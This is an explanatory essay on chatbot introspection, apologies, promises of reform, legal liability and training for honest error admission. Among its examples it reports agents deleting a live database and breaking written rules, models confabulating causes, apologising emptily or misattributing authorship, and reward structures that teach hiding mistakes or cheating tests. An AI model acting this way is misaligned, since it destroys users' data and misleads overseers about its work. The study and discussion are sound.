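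Lindsey's main method was to plant a known "thought" in a model. Lindsey recorded the model's activations when someone asked it to talk about a certain word, and subtracted the average for other words. Adding the difference to the activations in an unrelated conversation made the model represent the word without anyone mentioning it. Lindsey had told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named it correctly.

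Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. If an injection is as likely as not, a correct report from Opus 4.1 is therefore strong evidence of one, but a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

In one failure, the researchers injected "ocean" into Opus 4.1, which denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. A model may be influenced by something even while it writes "I was not influenced by that".

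The result also depended on explaining the set-up to the model. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Someone challenging a chatbot in public is more likely to ask a vague question like this one than to explain how its activations work.

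### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a user challenging a chatbot. A model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind. The researchers replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically said the word was an accident and apologised. Their answer was accurate, since they had not chosen the word.

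The researchers then injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, and Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the answer, did not have this effect. The model was evidently checking the word against some trace of what it had been about to write, and the injection had altered that trace. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect of the models tested.

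So a model can have real grounds for saying "I didn't mean to say that." But when Opus 4.1 accepted the planted word, it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example it confidently gave a plausible reason, and in another it gave one so odd that it backed away from it. In both cases the real cause was a researcher who had typed the word and altered the model's activations, and the model had no access to that fact. The same reply can therefore contain a grounded report of what the model intended and an invented explanation of the error.

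In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They gave the model an open-ended request, such as to think of a food, and began its answer with "Haggis is". The model then had to report whether someone else had written that opening. On the five subjects where it reliably detected short inserted openings, it put the probability at between 56% and 99%. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the request with those from a request specifically about haggis. The opening now matched what the model appeared to have planned, and the probability fell below 1% on four subjects and to 16% on the fifth.

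They could also make the model report that someone else had started an answer it had written freely, by swapping in the activations from a different request. This worked on all eight subjects they tried, though on some only when they made the swap at particular moments. It worked even just before the verdict, so the model seems to compare the answer with its plan only when someone asks. A model may therefore have information that would help correct a reply but not use it until someone raises the question.

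Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether newer models could recognise text that others had inserted into their responses. They chose harmless preferences that each model had expressed consistently, such as liking small independent games more than blockbusters. They then inserted text favouring the opposite choice and asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. More explicit questioning raised its best rate to 95%.

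When told only to continue a conversation that contained an inserted reply, almost all models did so without comment, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever objected. Opus 4.5 also sometimes corrected course without recognising why it needed to. In 28% of trials with a complete false answer earlier in the conversation, it returned to its usual preference but still identified the false answer as its own.

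Their tests on coding work are more worrying for anyone who wants an honest admission. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. In one case, hidden formatting tags had also revealed which text had been inserted, and removing them changed the results. When a chatbot writes that it would never have posted something, it may be judging whether the post fits its idea of itself, or relying on an irrelevant formatting detail, rather than checking a record of who wrote the post.

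### How far the introspection results hold up

Researchers have repeated the injection experiment in several open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites Vogel's 2025 replication in a Qwen coding model, where the answer depended largely on how the question was worded. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reproduced the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The evidence of an injection was clearer in the model's middle layers than in its last ones, so what a model writes may understate what it has detected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, again found the effect sensitive to the prompt. The models they tested could often detect that something was wrong but not identify what it was.

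Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even this may not be introspection. In Lindsey's design, altering the activations always made the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials that used the prompt, rather than altered activations, to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart.

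The researchers also re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so the models may not have needed access to their activations. When the researchers broke the link between labels and meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always guessing the most common label.

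Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot alter those models' activations. Their criticism also applies more strongly to the first experiment than to the one about planted words. In the planted-word experiment, the model accepted the word only when the matching concept came before the answer. A general ability to detect odd states would not explain that result. The check may still be a narrow mechanism with little connection to the rest of what a model writes about itself.

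The dispute has limited bearing on explanations of errors. Even if Lindsey is right, the experiments show only that a model can sometimes tell whether a word matches what it was about to write. Someone who asks why Grok said a photograph from Gaza was taken in Yemen wants to know which training text, search result or instruction led to the answer, and no experiment here shows that a model can find that by introspection. The traces also exist only in the conversation where the model wrote the words. If Grok later sees its old post quoted in another thread, it can judge whether the post looks like something it would write, but it has no stored plan to compare the post with.

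Singh and colleagues point out that people also confabulate about their own behaviour, and we still ask them for explanations. But a person who was present usually remembers at least some of what happened, whereas a chatbot in a new session may know about the event only from the accusation.

### What happened after six systems admitted the harm

The promise that an error won't happen again is easier to test, because anyone can repeat the request in a new session. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested six systems this way in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*. They asked each system to write a short message in which a man justifies digital abuse of a woman, such as tracking her location, threatening to expose her secrets or sharing intimate pictures without her consent. The 320 scenarios varied the relationship, the type of abuse, whether she had ever consented and how strongly she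 had resisted. Each scenario had five wordings, so every system received 1,600 prompts, each in a separate session.

Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer than 1% of the prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1%, leaving 142 that got through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%, leaving 54. Two people checked each of these 196 cases. The researchers counted a reply as a failure even if it came with a warning, because the user could still copy the justification. Most of Claude's failures included a warning.

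Lyu and colleagues then replied to the harmful outputs in the same conversation. They explained that the output justified a violation of consent and could enable coercion, asked the system to recognise the harm instead, and noted that the behaviour might be illegal under an EU directive on violence against women. Every system acknowledged the harm and accepted the criticism every time. The researchers sent the original prompts again in new sessions later that day and after seven days.

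| System | Prompts that got through | Harm acknowledged when criticised | Got through again the same day | Got through again after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 54 (100%) | 52 (96.3%) | 54 (100%) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 142 | 142 (100%) | 137 (96.5%) | 140 (98.6%) |
| The other four, together | 6,377 | 6,377 (100%) | At least 99% | At least 99% |

The acknowledgements did not predict whether a system would repeat the harm. Each system acknowledged the harm every time, then nearly always produced harmful output again when given the same request. Some variation between sessions is normal, so the few refusals on the first day do not suggest that the systems learned something and later lost it.

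We would expect this, since the criticism did not change the model's weights. In the new session, the context window contained only the request, as it had the first time, so a harmful reply was just as likely as it was before anyone objected.

Unchanged weights do not by themselves predict a repeat rate near 100%, however. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the chances that each prompt gets through in any one session. Among prompts that got through once, the expected share that do so again is

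(q₁² + q₂² + …) / (q₁ + q₂ + …).

If each of the 1,600 prompts had a 3.4% chance of getting past Claude, about 54 would get through the first time, but only about two of those would get through again. An observer would think the criticism had worked even though nothing had changed. The observed rates of 96% to 100% mean that Claude reliably refused most requests and reliably answered a small set, mostly those about a wife or partner, rather than failing at random.

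Someone who gets an apology, tries again and receives a good answer can make the same mistake. If the model makes the original error 10% of the time, a single retry will look like an improvement nine times out of ten. To tell whether the model had changed, one would have to repeat the question in many new sessions, and ideally compare the result with similar errors that nobody had criticised. Lyu and colleagues had no such comparison group, but because the sessions were separate, the criticism could not have affected the later answers.

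The tests were limited to English and to systems accessed through a programming interface in December 2025, with no system prompt and no memory. A consumer app with memory switched on might do better for the same user, but that memory would not help another user who made the same request.

### What can make a promise come true

A memory feature can carry a correction into later sessions by putting it back in the context window, so the rule that Yue's agent saved was more useful than its apology. But the rule works only if the software loads it, and even then the agent can break it. Yue's agent had already lost one written instruction, and the PocketOS agent confessed to violating its written principles. A saved rule makes better behaviour more likely in one user's sessions but doesn't guarantee it.

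Editing the system prompt can reach many more people. Lyu and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a preamble of about 60 to 80 words to each request. It described the request as subject to legal review, cited the EU directive, and told the system to treat justifications of digital abuse as harmful. The six systems then refused 1,918 of 1,920 requests. Mistral Small, which had refused none of the 1,600 original prompts, refused all 320 with the preamble. The systems could evidently recognise these requests as harmful, but didn't do so under their default settings.

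An operator could put similar text in every conversation, as xAI did with other rules when it edited Grok's prompts in July 2025. The change lasts only while the text stays there, and it doesn't affect products that use the same model without it. A strongly worded preamble might also make a system refuse harmless requests, such as one from a counsellor who wants to teach people to recognise an abuser's excuses. The operator would need to test for that before announcing that it had solved the problem.

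Only new training changes the weights and so affects every session. A developer may use criticised conversations in that training, but a chatbot cannot normally tell whether its developer will use the one it is in. Retraining can also fail outside the cases it covered, as Anthropic found when it trained models on situations resembling its tests. A new version may also have faults that the old one lacked, so the old version cannot promise how the new one will behave.

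Sometimes the most reliable fix is to change the software around the model, not the model itself. After the Replit incident, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones, a better rollback system and work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. An agent working in development cannot delete the live database if it has no access to it, however badly it reasons. This kind of fix doesn't depend on the agent's remorse or its memory of the incident, but it blocks only the actions that someone anticipated.

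### Wording the two claims

A model can keep its explanations within what it knows by stating the evidence along with the claim. The examples below are invented.

| What the model has | Wording that this supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A log of its commands | "The log shows that I deleted the table during the freeze." | "I panicked." |
| The user's account of another session | "I can't see that conversation. If the reply was as you quote it, it was wrong." | "Yes, I remember saying that." |
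| A mistake still visible in the chat | "I gave the wrong year. I may have confused two events, but I can't confirm that." | "I confused two events." |
| A developer's published explanation | "xAI attributed those posts to a change in the prompt." | "I know what went wrong in my system." |
| No test of a possible remedy | "I haven't tried a rollback. Try one before you rebuild anything." | "The data is gone for good." |
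| A correction in the chat and no memory | "I'll use the corrected figure in this conversation. A new one may repeat the mistake." | "I've learned from this." |
| A rule saved to a memory file | "I saved this rule, and later sessions should load it. It lowers the risk but can't rule out a repeat." | "It won't happen again." |
| An announced change by the operator | "Replit says it now separates test and live databases." | "I've fixed the problem." |

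The wording about the rollback matters most when someone is about to act on the answer. A model reporting damage should separate what it has observed from what it assumes, because a false report of permanent loss can lead to further loss.

A model can also evade the question by saying "I can't know why I wrote that." If it insulted someone after being instructed in the chat to write in an insulting style, it should point to the instruction as a likely cause. If its context window includes a search result containing the false claim, it should name the page. These are still inferences, but the user can check them, and they may help the operator find the fault. If the model has the tools, it can also test a suspected cause by running the same request with and without the instruction. Twenty such runs would support an explanation better than the transcript alone could.

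Uncertainty about the cause of an error does not justify uncertainty about the error itself. A model that can count four e's in "seventeen" should say plainly that three was wrong, even if it cannot explain why it wrote three. Confession training, which rewards a model for reporting honestly on its conduct in a separate statement, may make such admissions more common, but it cannot supply a record of the cause if the model never had one.

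A model that promises to change should say what will make the change last and whom it will affect. If nothing will make it last, the model can still tell the user how to report the error to the developer. It should not say that the developer will fix the error, and it should say that it has passed on the complaint only if it has used a tool to do so.

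## Whether an AI can apologise, and who should answer for it

A model can truthfully report that it made a mistake, but an apology is meant to do more than that. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that current chatbots cannot really apologise, however well they word the attempt. They know of no scholar who has defended the opposite view, but they make the argument because people may respond to a chatbot's apology during a conversation even if, on reflection, they would call it empty.

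In one example from Magnus and colleagues, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood the frustration and wanted to help make things right. Nothing in the conversation showed that it had ever given such an answer. If Magnus and colleagues are right, someone who really had lost the money would have to look to the operator or the developer for an apology.

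### Smith's twelve features

The philosopher Nick Smith calls the weightiest and most formal kind of apology a categorical apology, and lists twelve features of it. Magnus and colleagues call the opposite extreme a rote apology, such as the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold. The table compares a chatbot's reply with Smith's list. The entries on principles, intentions and emotions follow Magnus and colleagues, and the others are based on how chatbots have behaved.

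| Feature of a categorical apology | Can a chatbot's reply supply it? |
|---|---|
| 1. It gets the facts of the case right | Yes, if the model has a record of them |
| 2. It accepts responsibility for the wrong | In words |
| 3. The speaker is the party to blame, not a bystander | Disputed, since people built and deployed the model |
| 4. It faces each serious harm and doesn't substitute a lesser one | Yes, if the model knows what the harms were |
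| 5. It names the moral principles that the offender broke | Perhaps, and better systems may do so reliably |
| 6. Offender and victim share those principles | Unclear, since this takes commitment as well as words |
| 7. It treats the victim as a moral agent | In words |
| 8. It expresses regret without conditions | In words |
| 9. It reaches the victim | Only if the victim reads the reply |
| 10. The offender commits to reform and to making amends | Seldom, since lasting change usually depends on other people |
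| 11. The offender means it and isn't just following instructions | No |
| 12. The offender feels sorrow, guilt or sympathy | No |

This list alone doesn't show that chatbots can't apologise. Smith treats it as a benchmark, and many real apologies fall short of it. Someone who says sorry for arriving late, for example, rarely names the moral principle at stake. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that falling short shows only that chatbots don't make the weightiest kind of apology, so they offer further arguments for their stronger conclusion.

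### Why the right words may not be enough

The argument that an AI may be unable to apologise rests on the difference between describing something and doing it. When a judge delivers a verdict or an umpire calls a player out, the words change the situation because of who speaks them and when. A spectator who shouts "out" may be correct, but only the umpire's call puts the player out. Philosophers call such utterances performative, and "I apologise" is a standard example. A chatbot might therefore lack the standing to apologise even if it could make ordinary assertions.

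An apology also requires the speaker to see the offence as their own doing. Magnus and colleagues point out that a person who hears someone say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, not "I am angry". A chatbot writes "I" because its training text was full of other people's first-person sentences, and repeating such sentences does not give it first-person beliefs.

Their remaining argument is about moral agency. An apology repairs a relationship between two parties who can hold each other to account, and accepting one presupposes that the offender can commit to behaving differently. In their view, chatbots cannot make plans or sustain a relationship over time, and many lose the context when the user closes the window. Even if a chatbot did better afterwards, that would not show that its apology had expressed a decision to change. Chatbots also tend to apologise to anyone who complains,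 whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did that would be smoothing things over, and their apologies would carry little weight.

Memory features and agents' notes already weaken the point about lost context, and different training could make apologies less indiscriminate. The point about a change of heart would still apply after both improvements.

### Does it help to pretend?

Perhaps people could treat a chatbot's apology as a useful pretence. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has proposed something similar for assertions, in which a chatbot doesn't literally claim anything, but people can read its output as if it did and learn from the result. Magnus and colleagues compare this to finding a star by looking up from Orion's belt. People can use the imagined hunter to find real stars without believing in him. Likewise, someone who reads a chatbot's answer about train times as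 a claim can check the trains.

They argue that the same move achieves nothing for apologies. Pretending that a chatbot is sorry leads only to pretending other things about it, such as that it has intentions and cares about the user. It is more like a child's game in which the couch is a fire engine, where the only point is the fiction itself. They imagine a character in a computer game that apologises for forgetting the player's real birthday. The player can enjoy the fiction, but it serves no purpose outside the game.

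They do allow an exception. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes, and declined to apologise when it had made none, its apologies would tell people something about the world. A calculation with invented figures shows how much. Suppose that 17% of challenged answers are wrong and that a model apologises for 90% of those. If it also apologises for 90% of the correct answers, an apology leaves the chance of an error at 17%. If it apologises for only 5% of the correct ones, an apology raises that chance to

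(0.17 × 0.9) / (0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.05) = 79%.

A user would then have good reason to pay attention to the apology, even if the model felt nothing. Current chatbots are a long way from this. In the scripted challenges by Alnasser and colleagues, apologies reflected the user's tone better than they reflected any change in the answer.

Magnus and colleagues add that better systems might identify the principle that makes a particular harm wrong, or credibly signal that they will avoid similar errors. The benefits of elaborate chatbot apologies could then outweigh the risk of misleading people, provided users knew they were dealing with a machine. They give cautious advice to designers of present systems, and mention the option of chatbots that never write "I".

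### Replies to the argument

One reply is that language models have richer internal states than the argument assumes. Magnus and colleagues quote the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Magnus and colleagues are less convinced, and add that beliefs about the world would not amount to first-person attitudes.

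That last step is open to challenge, because people also learn the word "I" from others, so the origin of a chatbot's first-person language can't settle whether anything lies behind it. It matters more whether the system keeps track of which acts are its own. The experiments with planted words suggest that some models do this to a small degree, since Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes distinguish a word it had been about to write from one a researcher had inserted. This ability is nothing like remorse and doesn't carry over to another session, but researchers can measure it, and future models might have more of it.

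The argument from standing is also limited, because standing can be granted. An umpire's call counts because the people who run the game have agreed that it will, and a company could authorise a chatbot to deliver apologies on its behalf, as it might a receptionist. The apology would be the company's, and its value would depend on whether the company had decided to make amends.

Another way to answer is to look at what apologies achieve. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research, mostly from 2020 to 2023, on apologies by AI systems and sorts the effects of an apology into three groups. Affective effects comfort the victim and restore some dignity. Regulatory effects reaffirm the standard of conduct that the offender broke. Informative effects help the victim understand what went wrong and what to expect in future. An AI system could plausibly produce all of these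 effects without feeling sorry.

This view still sets demanding conditions, however. Harland and colleagues conclude that a system must attribute fault correctly, explain what caused its behaviour and adapt afterwards. To apologise unprompted, it must also detect the failure. They add that a valid admission of responsibility requires the offender to understand and control its actions. Current chatbots often fail at each step. ChatGPT took the blame for advice it had never given and made up a bias to explain it, and the six systems that Lyu and colleagues criticised acknowledged the harm and then repeated it nearly every time. Critics can reject such apologies because of these failures, without settling whether a machine can feel.

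The affective part of an apology may work even when the rest fails. An early study in the review found that an apology restored how much people liked a machine but did less to restore their view of its intelligence. Lee and colleagues (2010), cited by Magnus and colleagues, found that people judged an apologetic robot both more likeable and more competent. The studies disagree about competence, but both results are worrying if the fault remains, because people then feel better about a system that is no more reliable. Harland and colleagues warn that excessive trust can put users at risk.

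The most practical reply is that readers benefit when a model's output identifies a wrong figure and gives the right one, whatever is happening inside the model. The arguments of Magnus and colleagues don't count against this, because they are willing to grant that people can treat a chatbot's output as claims about the world. Getting the facts right and facing each harm are parts of a categorical apology, but they too can help readers regardless of the model's inner states. The philosophical dispute is about remorse and commitment, so a model can retract a claim before that dispute is settled.

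Magnus and colleagues also suggest a reason why an AI's apologies should be accurate. An apology reflects a record of who did what to whom, and that record can be wrong even though an apology isn't true or false in the way a claim is. A chatbot that apologises for something it didn't do gives the user a false record, even if the user never mistakes the chatbot for a person.

Saying "sorry" is a courtesy in small matters, and Magnus and colleagues accept that rote apologies have some value as politeness. But they think a rote apology may be insulting after serious harm. A woman who found that Grok had undressed her in a public picture would probably care much more about getting the picture removed than about an apology from Grok, and removing it is up to the people who run the service.

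### The headlines about Grok

In January 2026, news outlets attributed apologies and explanations to Grok after it had written both a remorseful and a defiant letter, each at a user's request, about a sexualised image of two young girls. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Reuters's began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images", and CNBC reported that Grok had said it was "urgently fixing" the issue. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, from the newsletter The Present Age, collected examples of this coverage and argued that it let xAI avoid responsibility.

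The complaint could apply to Grok's letter, the reporting or xAI's silence, and imagining a change to one at a time helps show where it applies.

If Grok had refused to write the letter, xAI would have been just as silent, and the account would have gone on producing pictures. Much of the letter was accurate. Grok gave the date, described the image and acknowledged that making it might have broken US law. But it also wrote that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues", a claim about what people at the company were doing. Techdirt found no evidence of any change. Unless Grok had a company statement to rely on, it should not have made that claim. The objection therefore does count against the letter, but mainly against the sentence in which Grok spoke for xAI.

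If the headlines about the same letter had read "Grok writes apology at user's request; xAI does not explain images", readers would have learned that nobody responsible had answered. The objection is strongest here. According to Techdirt, most of the outlets did not mention that a user had requested a "heartfelt apology", so readers could not tell how little the letter meant. Reuters later changed its headline and added reporting.

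The newsletter also argues that Grok didn't say anything at all, because it isn't sentient, but its case against the headlines doesn't depend on that claim. A reporter can reasonably quote a chatbot's output to show how the product behaves, and the two letters side by side were good evidence of that. The mistake was to present the output as the company's position, which would have been wrong even if Grok were conscious, because a conscious chatbot wouldn't speak for xAI unless xAI had authorised it.

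Finally, if xAI had explained the pictures and announced what it would change, Grok's letter would have mattered little. The company was also in the best position to find out the extent of the harm. The letter expressed regret for a single image. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) later reported estimates that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Smith's fourth feature is meant to rule out apologising for a small part of a much larger wrong, and Grok could hardly have met it while replying in a single thread.

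xAI had made the reporters' mistake easier, too. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* records, the company had used Grok's own account for its apology the previous July, so a reporter had some reason to think that the account might carry official statements. This is only a partial excuse, because the letter was a reply to a user who had asked for it.

Official statements need checking as well. On 14 January, X said it had "implemented technological measures" to restrict the Grok account. According to a Futurism timeline, the standalone Grok app and website were still generating photorealistic nude images of real people the next day.

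### What xAI could offer in July 2025

xAI's apology of July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, contained things that only the company could supply. It opened with "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced". According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025), xAI blamed a system update that had made Grok draw on users' existing posts, including extremist ones. It said that the code had been live for 16 hours, and that it had now removed the code and restructured the system.

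In a passage of the statement that Willison quotes, xAI also said it had reached its diagnosis through "multiple ablations and experiments", which means taking out parts of the instructions and seeing whether the bad behaviour stopped. Grok, answering a user in a thread, could not have run those tests on the live system or removed the code.

By naming a cause, xAI also let outsiders dispute its account. KnowTechie reports that the historian Angus Johnston did so by pointing to hateful posts that Grok had started without provocation. If he was right, imitation of other users can't be the whole explanation, though xAI also listed an instruction not to be afraid to offend people, which might account for some of those posts. Outsiders could test the fix too, but Grok's later repetition of the "MechaHitler" meme came from a web search, so it doesn't show that xAI had left the old code in place.

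The apology still fell far short of Smith's benchmark. Its opening sentence did not mention Jews, whom the posts had attacked, and the phrase "behavior that many experienced" placed the wrong in the chatbot's conduct rather than in anyone's decision to release the update. But the apology came from people who could investigate the failure and change the system, and it gave critics a specific account to check. Grok's letter six months later gave a date, a description of one image, and an assurance about xAI that Grok was in no position to give.

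### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts have decided who is responsible for a chatbot's statements without asking whether the chatbot is sorry. The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, flew and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get a refund.

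In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The honest admission and proposed fix did not compensate Moffatt for the lost money.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

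To win a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show not only that the chatbot's information was untrue or misleading, but also that Air Canada owed a duty of care and had been negligent in giving the information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

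### Later rulings

Moffatt, a small-claims decision from British Columbia, has limited authority, but two German courts reached similar conclusions in May 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares Moffatt with a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments, had falsely told users that its two celebrity doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it using only accurate material. The court answered that Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. The company had shown this control after the complaint by quickly having an instruction and a word filter added to stop the false answers.

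Aesthetify had also admitted the error and called it a regrettable technical mishap. But it refused to sign an enforceable undertaking to pay a penalty for any repeat, so the court held that the risk of repetition remained despite the apology and a working fix, and prohibited the claims. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

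In the other case, Google's AI summaries of search results had accused a publishing house of dishonest business practices by mixing it up with unrelated firms. No such connection appeared in the linked pages. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, treated the summaries as Google's own statements and issued an interim injunction against most of the accusations. Google argued that users could check the links and knew they should. The court replied that a statement's maker is not normally free from liability just because others could disprove it by further research. It also noted that Google had not compared the summaries with their sources even after the publishers complained.

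In January 2026, a Chinese court ruled that an AI app's promise of compensation did not bind its developer, because an AI has no legal capacity to express an intention. The app had invented a university campus and insisted that it existed when a user objected. It offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only when he produced official admissions documents, according to City News Service. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service, not a product, so a provider is liable for an error only if it was at fault.

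The Hangzhou and Air Canada decisions do not conflict, because they dealt with different questions. Air Canada had to pay because it had carelessly misinformed a customer about its own fares, not because its chatbot had made a contract. A company can be responsible for a false statement by its chatbot without having to honour every promise the chatbot makes. A user who reads "we will compensate you" in a chatbot's apology should therefore confirm it with someone at the company.

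DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their websites tell people. That overstates Moffatt, which rested partly on the airline's lack of care, and the German orders, which were mainly about stopping false statements. No American court appears to have decided a similar case by June 2026. However, California's AB 316, a 2025 law, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and how far others share the fault.

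### Who can properly say what

All of these rulings focused on the people behind the chatbot rather than the chatbot itself. The philosophical argument supports the same approach, because commitments need someone who can keep them. But the model is often the first to answer a challenge, and it can provide part of an apology.

| | Can properly say | Should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | That an output was wrong or harmful, what replaces it, what the available records show, and where to complain | The company's regret, its legal position, offers of compensation, and fixes that nobody has announced |
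| **The operator** | That it is sorry for what its service did, what it had instructed the model to do, and what it will remove, refund or change | Explanations of the model's training that the developer has not confirmed |
| **The developer** | What its tests showed about the cause, which products the fault affects, and how it has changed the model | Apologies for instructions that the operator wrote |

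An operator can rarely pass all the responsibility on to the developer. Aesthetify had hired another firm to build its chatbot, but the court held Aesthetify responsible because it had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. The court also held Aesthetify responsible for the firm it had hired. When one company is both developer and operator, as xAI is for Grok, both rows apply to it. A private person who runs an agent is an operator too, so the matplotlib agent's "truce" could not replace a personal apology from whoever had set it running.

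The operator is also better able than the model to help a victim who isn't in the conversation. Grok's letter went to a user who had asked for it, not to the girls in the picture. The people who run a service may be able to find out whose photographs it altered, remove the results and contact those affected. A model with a tool for recording complaints can help, but someone at the company then has to read them.

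A brief "sorry" from the model does no harm as long as it accompanies a real correction and doesn't suggest that the company has apologised. Companies could make the difference between the model's apology and their own clearer by publishing their statements from an account the chatbot never uses. A chatbot challenged about a serious incident could then link to the company's statement, or say that it has found none.

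## How models are trained to admit and correct errors

A model often answers a challenge before anyone at the company has seen it, so it matters a lot whether training has taught the model to admit faults accurately. This is hard to teach because training rewards what a grader can see, while admissions are most needed for faults the grader misses.

### What different rewards teach

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores a model's replies may be a person, another model or an automatic test. The table gives invented scores for five ways of handling a challenge under three kinds of grading.

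| The answer, and what the model does when challenged | Grader marks down any fault it notices | Grader scores the tone | Grader checks the reply against the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the model defends it | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the model apologises but keeps it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the model corrects it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, and the model defends it | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right, and the model apologises and withdraws it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

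If a grader penalises mistakes but misses 70% of the ones the model doesn't admit, the model learns to hide them. After a mistake, its expected score is 0.7 for defending the answer and 0 for admitting the error. If the grader scores tone, the model learns to make empty apologies, because it gets full marks for saying sorry whether or not it fixes anything. It even scores higher for apologising for a correct answer than for standing by it.

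Checking replies against the facts rewards the right behaviour in every row, but it needs a grader who already knows whether the answer was right. For many tasks, developers don't have one. Most of the training methods below are attempts to work without one.

### Confession training

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report separately on its own answers. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, including implied ones, assesses whether the answer satisfied each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. The answer receives its usual score for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the answer's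 score.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating. Their example is a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. A model trained on the test results will learn the trick. The judge of the confession may be just as easy to fool. Let t be the chance that it believes a false denial, and v the chance that it accepts a true admission. Then

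cheat and deny: 0.5 + t

cheat and admit: 0.5 + v.

The 0.5 appears in both lines because the model keeps its task reward whether or not it admits the trick, so admitting it earns more whenever v is greater than t. If t is 0.5 and v is 0.9, denial earns 1.0 and admission earns 1.4. If admission also cancelled the task reward, it would earn only 0.9, less than denial.

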